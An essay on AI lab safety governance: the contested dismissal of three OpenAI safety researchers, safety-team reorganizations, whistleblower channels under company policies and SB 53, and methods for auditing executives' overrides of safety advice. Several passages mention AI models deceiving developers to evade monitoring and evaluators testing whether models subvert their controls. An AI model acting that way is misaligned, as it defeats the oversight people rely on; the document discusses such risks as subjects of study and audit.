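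Balesni was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep their models monitorable, so that people can catch bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning. The work required talking to outsiders, and he said he had coordinated it with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three employees for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

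All three denied leaking information for an article in The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They pointed out that the article had damaged their own work on the subject. They had also heard rumors accusing them of sharing a board-level memo, but OpenAI had never put that allegation to them.

The letter by Korbak and colleagues is mostly about the people still working at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to give outside evaluators continuing access, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR or narrowing evaluators' access.

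OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

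### Unanswered questions

The two sides' accounts could both be true. If Korbak sent METR something that OpenAI considered off limits, he could describe that as talking to METR and the company could describe it as mishandling sensitive information. The dispute would then be about what the rules allowed when he sent it. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues describe policies that the company was still writing.

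Documents could settle much of this. Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive should both be dated. Balesni's exchanges with his managers would show what he told them he was sharing. An investigator would also need Korbak's messages to METR and the policy as it stood when he sent them. By 9 October OpenAI had published none of these records. Outsiders also don't know who made the decision, whether the SSC heard about it beforehand, or whether OpenAI judged three quite different kinds of conduct by the same standard. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel files private, but it can still give each person the allegations in writing.

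This is a contested personnel case, and nobody has shown that it involved an override. None of the three describes a recommendation that an executive rejected before dismissing the person who made it. Balesni's explanation of OpenAI's motive is his belief, and both he and OpenAI have an obvious interest in whether people accept it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, described a similar dispute. *OpenAI #8*, a blog post from that year, relays his claim that the main official reason for his dismissal was a document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. He also said the company told him that a memo about security was why it dismissed him instead of just warning him. OpenAI later denied that his concerns led to his departure. In both cases the employee got into trouble over information shared with outside researchers, but two contested cases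 can't establish a pattern of retaliation.

Whoever is right, an employee who knows that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not what they did wrong, will avoid anything similar, including conduct that OpenAI wants to encourage. Wang drew the harshest conclusion, that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups could be next. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing examples of what staff may and may not share, without discussing the three cases. If the three did deliberately pass on secrets, ignoring it would also have done harm, because a company that can't trust its staff with confidential information will give outside evaluators less of it.

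### Reorganizing the safety teams

A company can also weaken objectors without dismissing anyone. In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left during a reorganization that placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* also reports critics' argument that a safety team inside the research division has less independence and less power to delay a product.

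The Financial Times put the disputed closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of that month. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story, which described senior staff in existing teams taking over those subjects. Both sides agree on that arrangement and mostly dispute whether to call it a team.

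TNW makes a good case that spreading the work could help. A central risk team can become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on", and its members may not know the models as well as the people who build them. A biologist who sits with the engineers can hear about a weak filter weeks before a formal review. OpenAI also slowed Astra's release in August, after the reorganization, so the company could evidently still hold back a release.

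The danger is that nobody considers the risks together. Suppose the biology lead finds a filter slightly weak, the cybersecurity lead finds the account checks slightly weak, and each writes "acceptable, with reservations". An attacker who can open a hundred accounts can keep trying the filter until it fails, so the combination may justify a delay that neither weakness would justify alone. The SAG could notice this only if both reservations reach it in writing.

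A company can separate the job of finding problems from the job of recommending a delay. Specialists can look for problems alongside the engineers, while someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch signs the recommendation. NASA's technical authorities work on roughly this principle. However, a separate reporting line for safety doesn't solve everything. At OpenAI, the head of safety was the one who told Korbak that the company no longer trusted him.

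A more ordinary problem is that frequent reorganization takes the people who wrote the advice out of their roles. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. In early 2026 it disbanded its mission alignment team and moved the seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Dylan Scandinaro had led Preparedness for about five months when OpenAI moved him to study AI systems that improve themselves. An earlier Preparedness leader, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down without a company announcement and become an intern at OpenAI, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

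None of this is evidence that OpenAI moved anyone for objecting. But a manager who wanted to get rid of an objector would probably try a transfer first, because it needs less explanation than a dismissal, so rules against retaliation should cover transfers and changes of duties. Before a team closes, its leader should list every recommendation management hasn't answered, and a named successor should sign for each one so that the company can't drop an objection by losing track of it.

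### Can staff report an override that breaks no rule?

An employee who is afraid to use the ordinary dissent procedure may prefer a confidential reporting channel. But companies usually design these channels for reporting misconduct, and overruling safety staff usually isn't misconduct.

#### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic's channel is for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version published in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they were about the officer. Anthropic says a revision released to staff in February 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful to a junior employee who has seen something odd but doesn't want to accuse anyone.

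Anthropic's staff can now raise concerns, anonymously or by name, with the RSO, with at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO, and possibly with others. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report proves true, document what it found and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. Because the board's quarterly updates cover every report, management can't keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it.

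If the report is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. This is better than sending it only to the president, but that board member could be the chief executive, who approves risk decisions jointly with the RSO. Requiring a non-executive director would prevent this. The RSP has no matching rule for reports about the chief executive.

Anthropic's policy wouldn't cover an ordinary override, because the decision belongs to the chief executive and the RSO, who comply with the RSP even if they reject everything their staff advised. An employee could report them for withholding internal feedback from the board, but not for reading the feedback and disagreeing with it.

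#### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI used to have a similar limit. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) defined AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies on developing, testing or using AI safely. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took effect in January, also covers concerns about "the safety or societal impact of OpenAI's technology", so an employee can use it to object to a lawful override. The policy offers ways to report anonymously and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

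AIWI had assessed OpenAI's older policy with a group of experts and sent its findings to the company's leadership. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. Of the three channels compared here, OpenAI's has the best scope for reporting overrides.

The October dismissals show that a policy can protect an employee for raising a concern while the company punishes them for how they handled the information behind it. Widening the policy's scope can't fix this. If a researcher attaches a confidential test result to a message about a weak filter, the company may have grounds to dismiss them for the attachment even if the policy protects the message. Staff need to know in advance which attachments they can safely send, and to whom.

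#### California's SB 53

SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. It protects all employees who report violations of its requirements, but only "covered employees" who report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. One such incident is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. A researcher who tests models for such deception seems to qualify. It is less clear whether an engineer who notices a dangerous flaw while working on the billing system would, and that doubt may discourage the engineer from reporting it.

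The law requires large developers to give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. Employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. A lawful override can meet the first condition. Moreno's might, because she expects her customers to get about five dangerous answers about pathogens a month, but an override that led only to a flattering chatbot almost certainly wouldn't.

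The company must give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes an exception for any officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. This exception is broader than Anthropic's rule for the RSO because it can also apply to a chief executive.

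If an employee sues for retaliation and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A company can do that much more easily with a dated, written reason than with one a manager gave aloud. The letter from Korbak and colleagues doesn't invoke SB 53, and it isn't known whether any of them had made a report protected by the law.

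| Channel | Who receives a report | What must follow | Does it cover a lawful override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | The RSO or another executive; a board member if the report is about the RSO | A prompt investigation, written findings and quarterly updates to the board | No |
| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, 2026 | People with a legitimate need to know | Careful handling and no retaliation | Yes |
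| SB 53's internal channel | The company, then its officers and directors | Monthly updates to the employee; quarterly reports to officers and directors | Only if it poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |

Monthly and quarterly updates come too late to affect a release planned for Monday, so these channels can't replace a fast dissent procedure. They are more useful when that procedure has failed, for example because a manager told the safety committee not to file its recommendation.

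They also work only if staff know about them, and AIWI reports that many AI employees don't know their company's policy. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that SB 53 requires yearly written notice, which covered employees must acknowledge. It is harder to build trust through a notice, and AIWI suggests measuring trust by signs such as the share of reports that are anonymous. If that share rose from 20% to 60% in the months after a controversial dismissal, directors should ask why more people had become afraid to give their names.

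### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

SB 53 protects disclosures to government authorities and to people inside the company who can deal with the problem. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR is neither, so an employee who sends it a document relies for protection on whatever the company has agreed to.

Some secrecy is necessary, because people could use a description of how to get past a safety filter to do so, and a competitor could use the details of an unreleased model. But evaluators can't tell a company much it doesn't already know if they see only what it is happy to publish.

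A narrow project makes the problem manageable. METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model with published weights, to cross its danger thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, followed OpenAI's guidelines, and had to submit its text for approval. Its 17 recommendations went to OpenAI's researchers and the SAG. The approval requirement weakens METR's independence, but staff at least knew what the project covered. An accident investigation can't be limited this way because nobody knows at the start which documents will matter.

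For that kind of work, a company could sort information by the harm it would do if it got out:

| Information | Rule for a named contact at an approved evaluator |
|---|---|
| Test results, methods, the timeline of an incident, staff's opinions of the risk | Share freely |
| Dangerous test requests, working attacks, designs of unreleased models | Share only in a secure workspace that logs every document |
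| Model weights, customers' private data, executives' emails, legal advice | Ask first; a reviewer on call answers within four hours |

Staff's opinions belong in the first row because the evaluator most needs to hear them, and if staff needed permission to share them, the company could silence a critic by delaying. The log in the second row protects both sides, since neither has to rely on memory if they later disagree about what an employee shared. If the reviewer misses the four-hour deadline, the request should go to the chair of the safety committee, because treating silence as permission would be reckless when the request involves model weights.

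The company will have to change these rules as an investigation develops. Each change should apply only from the time staff receive it. An employee who reports an accidental breach within a day shouldn't lose their job for that breach alone, because otherwise people will hide their mistakes and the company will find out too late to limit the damage.

Suppose the engineer at Moreno's lab emails the 200 dangerous test requests to a biologist at an approved evaluator, realizes the requests should have gone through the secure workspace, and reports the mistake an hour later. The lab should delete the email and issue a warning. If the engineer had sent the requests to a newspaper, dismissal could be fair even if the objection to the filter was correct. In either case, the lab should judge the disclosure as it would judge one by an employee who had never objected.

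To make that possible, the lab should put the allegation in writing, quote the rule with the date it took effect, and give the engineer a few days to answer. The lab can cut off the engineer's access to sensitive systems immediately, so the wait needn't risk further leaks. Someone who wasn't involved in the dispute over the filter should make the decision.

If the employee has filed an objection or worked with an outside evaluator in the past year, the board's safety committee should also see the allegation and the answer before a dismissal takes effect. An employee who expected to be dismissed could file a flimsy objection to get this extra review. The committee would read the objection too, so the employee would gain only a few more days of pay. If a lab dismissed three such people a year, its directors would have three more files to read.

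## Auditing overrides afterwards

When Ana Moreno overruled the safety committee at the hypothetical lab, its directors had a few days to examine one decision. An auditor who arrives a year later can't stop the release, but can interview the people involved, read the logs and compare the decision with all the others the lab made that year. The auditor might then notice that Moreno has given the same excuse ten times, or that the lab released three models without review.

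The auditor first identifies the lab's decisions to overrule its safety staff and picks some to examine closely. For each one, the auditor checks whether people followed the rules, judges whether the decision was reasonable and looks at how it turned out. After reporting, the auditor returns to check whether the lab has fixed any problems the audit found.

### Start from the releases

An auditor who starts with the lab's file of override records will see only what executives chose to record. If they logged 40 overrides and left out six, the file will contain no trace of the six. Those six are probably worse than average, because an executive has most reason to leave out a decision that would be hard to defend.

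The auditor should build their own list of overrides from documents that exist for other reasons. The release system records every model that engineers give to customers, and safety staff write test reports whether or not anyone later overrules them. The auditor matches each release to a safety report, each report to a recommendation, and each recommendation to what the lab did. Releases must include new features, wider access and internal use, since any of these can expose people to a risk that nobody has reviewed. Billing records are a useful check on the release system because a different department keeps them.

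Suppose the lab made 30 releases in the year and its safety staff made 400 recommendations. The auditor finds safety reports for only 27 of the releases. The auditor then compares the recommendations with what happened and finds 46 departures, six more than the log contains. This comparison is the most important step in the audit, and at five minutes per recommendation it takes only about 33 hours.

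A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, and often has an innocent explanation.

| What doesn't match | Possible explanations | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| A release has no safety report | A bypass, or a minor update that the rules exempt | Who classed it as exempt, and when |
| A release departs from the advice and has no override record | An unrecorded override, or a change that safety staff agreed to orally | Messages between the two sides |
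| The advice changed shortly before the release | Pressure, or new evidence | Earlier drafts, and a private talk with whoever wrote them |
| A rule change made the advice irrelevant | An ordinary revision, or one meant to avoid a finding | The models awaiting a decision on that date |
| A model with a safety report never went out | The lab took the advice, or uses the model internally | Internal access logs |

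Documents won't show cases where a manager persuaded someone not to write any advice. To find those cases, the auditor has to ask current and former staff directly.

### Drawing a sample

The auditor should read all 40 one-page records, since that takes only a day or so. Verifying a record by interviewing the people involved, going through the logs and rerunning a test might take a week, so the auditor can verify only some of them.

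Suppose that 4 of the 40 logged records have a serious flaw that only a close check would uncover, such as a safeguard that wasn't running when the executive signed. The auditor picks 10 of the 40 at random. The chance that all 10 are sound is 36/40 × 35/39 × … × 27/31, or about 30%, so the auditor finds at least one flawed record about 70% of the time. Checking 20 records would raise that to about 95%. If only one of the 40 records were flawed, a sample of 10 would include it 25% of the time.

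An auditor who finds nothing wrong in ten of 40 override records can't conclude that the other 30 are sound. The audit report should state how many records the auditor checked and how many there were, so that readers can judge the result.

The auditor can improve on a purely random sample by choosing some cases deliberately. If 10 of the 40 logged overrides involved severe risks, the auditor should check all 10, along with the six unlogged overrides and the three releases without a safety report. A random sample of 10 from the other 30 logged overrides brings the total to 29 cases, or about seven weeks' work for four people. A few recommendations that executives accepted are also worth checking, because accepted recommendations will include advice that someone pressed the staff to soften. The auditor should choose the sample only after the lab has handed over its records, so that staff don't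 have time to tidy the ones they know the auditor will read.

### Checking the procedure

For each case, the auditor checks whether safety staff filed their advice before the decision, whether the right person signed, whether the directors heard in time, whether any objector got an answer, and whether access ended on the expiry date. Each time and date should come from a system that the signatory doesn't control. Moreno's record puts the start of customer access at 09:00 on Monday, but the server logs will show when the first customer request arrived. If it arrived on Sunday, she released the model early.

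A lab should take procedure seriously before a major breach occurs. Anthropic, for example, reported four minor shortfalls after its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and concluded that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

In a procedural check, the auditor can hold a company only to rules it has adopted. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires executives to record why they rejected advice, so an auditor could find no recorded reasons at either company and still report full compliance.

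### Judging the decision without hindsight

Once people know that a decision ended badly, they tend to think anyone could have seen it coming. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), volunteers considered whether a city should have paid for precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged the question in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those who learned that the flood had happened thought the city negligent for not paying. Auditors, directors and journalists will be prone to the same mistake.

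The best protection against hindsight is to keep the outcome from the people who judge the decision. One member of the audit team assembles a file containing only what the executive had when signing. Others read the file and write down their judgment before they learn what happened. They should get harmless cases as well as harmful ones, so that they don't assume a case ended badly because they were asked to review it. If an incident made the news, reviewers will probably know the outcome already, so the auditor can instead give them a batch of similar overrides from the same year and ask them to rank the decisions by how well the evidence supported them. If the well-known failure ranks in the middle, the executive was probably unlucky, though it's also possible that all the decisions in the batch were poor.

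Reviewers should ask whether a careful person with the same evidence could have made the decision, even if they would have decided differently themselves. They also have to consider what the executive could easily have found out, because otherwise an executive could pass the audit by not asking. Moreno, for example, relied on a second filter that engineers had partly tuned on the test requests, although a test on 200 new requests would have taken only a day or two.

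Breaking the decision into claims makes it easier to audit. Apollo Research, a safety lab that tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. An override record contains many such claims. Moreno's includes a miss rate of 2.5%, a forecast of about five dangerous answers a month and a promise that staff will read every conversation about pathogens within a day. An auditor can test each claim separately, and may find that the decision was defensible even though one of the claims behind it was not.

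The nonprofit evaluator METR reached a mixed verdict of this kind on Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An audit that checked only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right would have missed the disagreement about the threshold, which could matter for the next model.

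METR could do this because it had read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but a reader would have assumed the speedup was further below two. An auditor judging an executive's decision needs the version the executive read.

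### What a clean record proves

An executive whose overrides have caused no harm will feel vindicated, even if each one was risky. Suppose each override independently carries a 5% chance of an incident. The probability that ten in a row pass without one is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so an executive who took that risk every time would more likely than not have a spotless record after ten overrides.

Ten overrides without an incident are weak evidence even against large risks. If the true incident rate were 26%, a run of ten without an incident would still happen about one time in 20. To rule out a 5% rate with the same confidence, the lab would need 59 overrides in a row without an incident, and by then the next release might use a quite different model. Ten clean overrides are almost no evidence against a catastrophe with a one in 1,000 chance per override, because they would occur 99% of the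 time even if that risk were real.

The auditor learns more by comparing what executives predicted with what happened. Moreno expected about five dangerous answers a month. If staff counted 22 in the first month, the auditor knows her evidence was wrong, even if nobody used the answers to hurt anyone.

Banks have long tracked overrides. A loan officer, for example, will sometimes lend to an applicant whom the bank's statistical scoring model would have turned down. In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervise US banks, told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. They said that a model often needed revising if its override rate was high or if overrides consistently improved on it. The method is sound whether or not the guidance has since changed,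 but a company that cites the guidance should use the version in force.

At an AI company, the safety staff's recommendation takes the place of the model's score. If overrides repeatedly prove harmless and the forecasts behind them accurate, the staff's tests may be too strict. If the forecasts keep proving too optimistic, the executives are the problem. A high override rate is a reason to question both the tests and the executives.

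The comparison with banks is limited because a large bank can follow thousands of loans and see most defaults within a few years, whereas an AI lab has perhaps 40 overrides a year and hopes never to see the worst outcome. A bank also doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a lab doesn't find out what a model would have done if it hadn't delayed the release. The lab can partly fill that gap. If it delayed a release by a month to repair a filter, it can later run real requests through the old filter and count how many dangerous ones would have got past.

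### Reports and repairs

The full report should go to the directors before management can edit it. It should include the number of overrides in the log, the number missing from it, the number of cases the auditor examined, and a list of any documents the lab refused to provide. The directors then need a list of repairs, each with a named owner and a deadline.

The auditor, not the owner, should decide when a repair is complete. At Moreno's lab, the obvious repair for the six missing records is to make the release system block any model that still has open advice. The auditor can test this in a few minutes by asking an engineer to release a dummy model with an unanswered objection on file. If the release goes through, the repair isn't finished, even if the owner has marked it done.

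A yearly audit leaves some decisions unexamined for months. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessment by outsiders with access inside the company, detailed public reports at least quarterly, and clear ways to escalate disputes.

### Internal auditors

A company's internal audit department is best placed to do most of this work. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett (2024) explains that internal auditors in other industries evaluate whether a company's risk management and governance are effective, and that they report to the board, not to senior management. Schuett argues that in an AI company they could find ineffective practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

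Such a department could see every override, since it works inside the company all year and confidentiality is no reason to exclude it. It could also judge the substance of those decisions, if the board asks it to and it employs people who understand the tests. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on the auditors' ability to recognize a bad practice. The department also reports privately, so nobody outside the company will know if the directors ignore it.

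SaferAI graded companies on their published frameworks, and most had nothing on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues warn that the lack of independent oversight may matter more as competition intensifies, because such oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety in other high-risk industries.

### Reviews of compliance

Outsiders can check whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) covers, among other things, who should do the review, what they may look at, how they should assess compliance, what they may disclose and how their findings should affect the company's plans. For each choice, the paper describes a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive version. Homewood, Williams and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and reassure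 outsiders, but also to cost money, risk leaks and possibly damage the company's reputation.

Anthropic's annual review is among the more modest audits. It covers only procedure, and the company's policy doesn't require it to publish the result. The reviewer might come across an override, for example while checking that the chief executive sent the staff's comments to the board. But the company passes if the comments reached the board on time, even if the chief executive rejected all of them for no good reason.

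Brundage and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding standard in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outside auditors to verify companies' safety claims and assess their practices, with deep, secure access to non-public information. They define four levels of assurance, from a limited audit of one system to continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. An override audit needs a level well above the lowest, because an executive who has hidden an override is already trying to deceive someone.

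### Outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic has a separate arrangement for its Risk Reports, in which reviewers do assess the substance. They comment on the quality of the reasoning, say where they disagree, recommend ways to reduce the risk and judge whether the company redacted too much. They can't disclose confidential information but can otherwise publish freely, including about how Anthropic behaved during the review.

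The policy requires such a review only when a Risk Report covers a model that can largely automate AI research and the public version of the report is so heavily redacted that readers couldn't assess its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable. It has asked for reviews more often than the policy requires, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can also order one.

These reviewers receive the Risk Report rather than the advice that executives rejected, but they can see material close to that advice. For the February 2026 report, METR received a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version. An auditor could compare such an internal review with the final report to see which criticisms the company had acted on. METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, with an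 appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion changed while Anthropic revised the report.

### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting access like an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company knows. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six members and that Anthropic couldn't veto their reports, though it can still redact them.

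An embedded assessor, an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a company, is the outsider most likely to see an override. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) described evaluators who could follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models, speak directly to staff and verify that it was keeping its safety commitments. METR could presumably compare staff's advice with executives' decisions and publish its opinion of both. Its first reports under the new terms, in November, instead covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and how dangerous that was.

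Those reports also showed that a lab can still control what the public reads after losing its veto over publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) was written under the older terms, which allowed Anthropic to block publication altogether, but Anthropic made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was written under the new terms, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

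The likely reason is that Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, whereas the November team saw a great deal of data that the company didn't want competitors to have. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. It let METR share its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. Readers of the November assessment can therefore see METR's main conclusions but can't check most of the reasons for them.

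### Four assessors at OpenAI

In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside AI models. None of the four is tasked with examining how OpenAI's leadership responds to advice.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, beginning in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation.

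The terms on what Apollo Research can publish about OpenAI would hinder an override audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an executive rejected her advice to delay a model, and her word is the only evidence. If OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can report OpenAI's refusal and how it limited the assessment, but not what she said.

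Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction would cover a decision to let staff use a dangerous model.

Other terms are better. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It could therefore request the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG) recommendation on a model and leadership's response, and even a refusal would be informative. It gives its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), and can take complaints there directly. If Transluce found an override, the directors would hear about it from someone who doesn't work for the chief executive.

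The pilot still gives Transluce less access than OpenAI had led people to expect. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the pilot with Sam Altman's promise of "employee level" access, and Transluce said its access wasn't comparable to that. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Illinois from 2028

All of these outside reviews depend on a company's consent. But Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to do so.

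A developer won't be able to cancel these audits after an embarrassing result. Whether the auditors look at overrides will depend on the standard they use. If they use the developer's own published framework, they will face the same limit as Anthropic's annual reviewer, since an executive who rejects safety advice usually still complies with the framework. Developers could fix this themselves before 2028 by amending their frameworks to require that overrides be recorded. The auditors could then check that this was done.

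| Auditor | Can it see overrides? | Can it judge their substance? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Yes, if the board gives it access | Yes, with enough expertise | The public doesn't see its findings |
| Anthropic's annual compliance review | Only where they bear on a procedural commitment | No | A bad decision can pass |
| Outside reviews of Risk Reports | Indirectly, through internal reviews | Yes, for the reasoning in the report | Reviewers have no right to the staff's comments |
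| METR inside Anthropic | Probably | Yes | Anthropic can redact the evidence |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Only within the agreed scope | Perhaps, if OpenAI grants access | Staff's accounts need OpenAI's confirmation |
| Illinois audits | Probably, where they bear on compliance | Unlikely, if the standard is the company's own framework | They don't begin until 2028 |

### Can an auditor afford to annoy the company?

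Companies choose most of these auditors, and an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic is paying Accenture, a large consulting firm, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

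METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them, as *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) says it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts lab staff. He adds that METR is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, though banks can't dismiss their supervisors.

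METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, as Gyges points out, but an auditor who can only publish has some power as long as the company would find it embarrassing to end the arrangement. Anthropic's policy bars its Risk Report reviewers from having a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there. It doesn't bar friendships. The field is so small that doing so would exclude most of the people who know enough to do the work.

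A company can reduce the problem by taking the choice of auditor away from the executives whose decisions the auditor will examine. In American listed companies, the board's audit committee hires the accounting firm, which has to replace its lead partner on the audit after five years. The directors responsible for safety could hire the override auditor in the same way, for a fixed three-year term that management can't cut short. They could also give a second auditor a few of the same cases each year. If the two disagree about most of them, the directors will know that either one auditor is too lenient or the standard is unclear.

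Auditors may well lack a clear standard for judging an override. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing has run ahead of the science, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. That is a strong objection to a confident verdict on a decision about such a system, but it hardly affects the rest of the audit. Auditors can establish that three releases had no safety report, or that the directors heard about an override four days late, without a science of AI risk.

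### Keeping secrets without hiding overrides

In September Amodei called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence. Yet both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have lab employees watch evaluators work. That might protect a secret training method, but it would undermine an override audit, because few engineers will criticize an executive's decision while a colleague watches. Interviews about overrides should be private, even if the company supervises access to its code.

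*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This makes sense when the finding is a way around a safety filter, which criminals could use, but less sense when the finding is that an executive ignored advice, which nobody can exploit. A company could have 30 days to respond to the first kind of finding and a few days to correct factual errors in the second.

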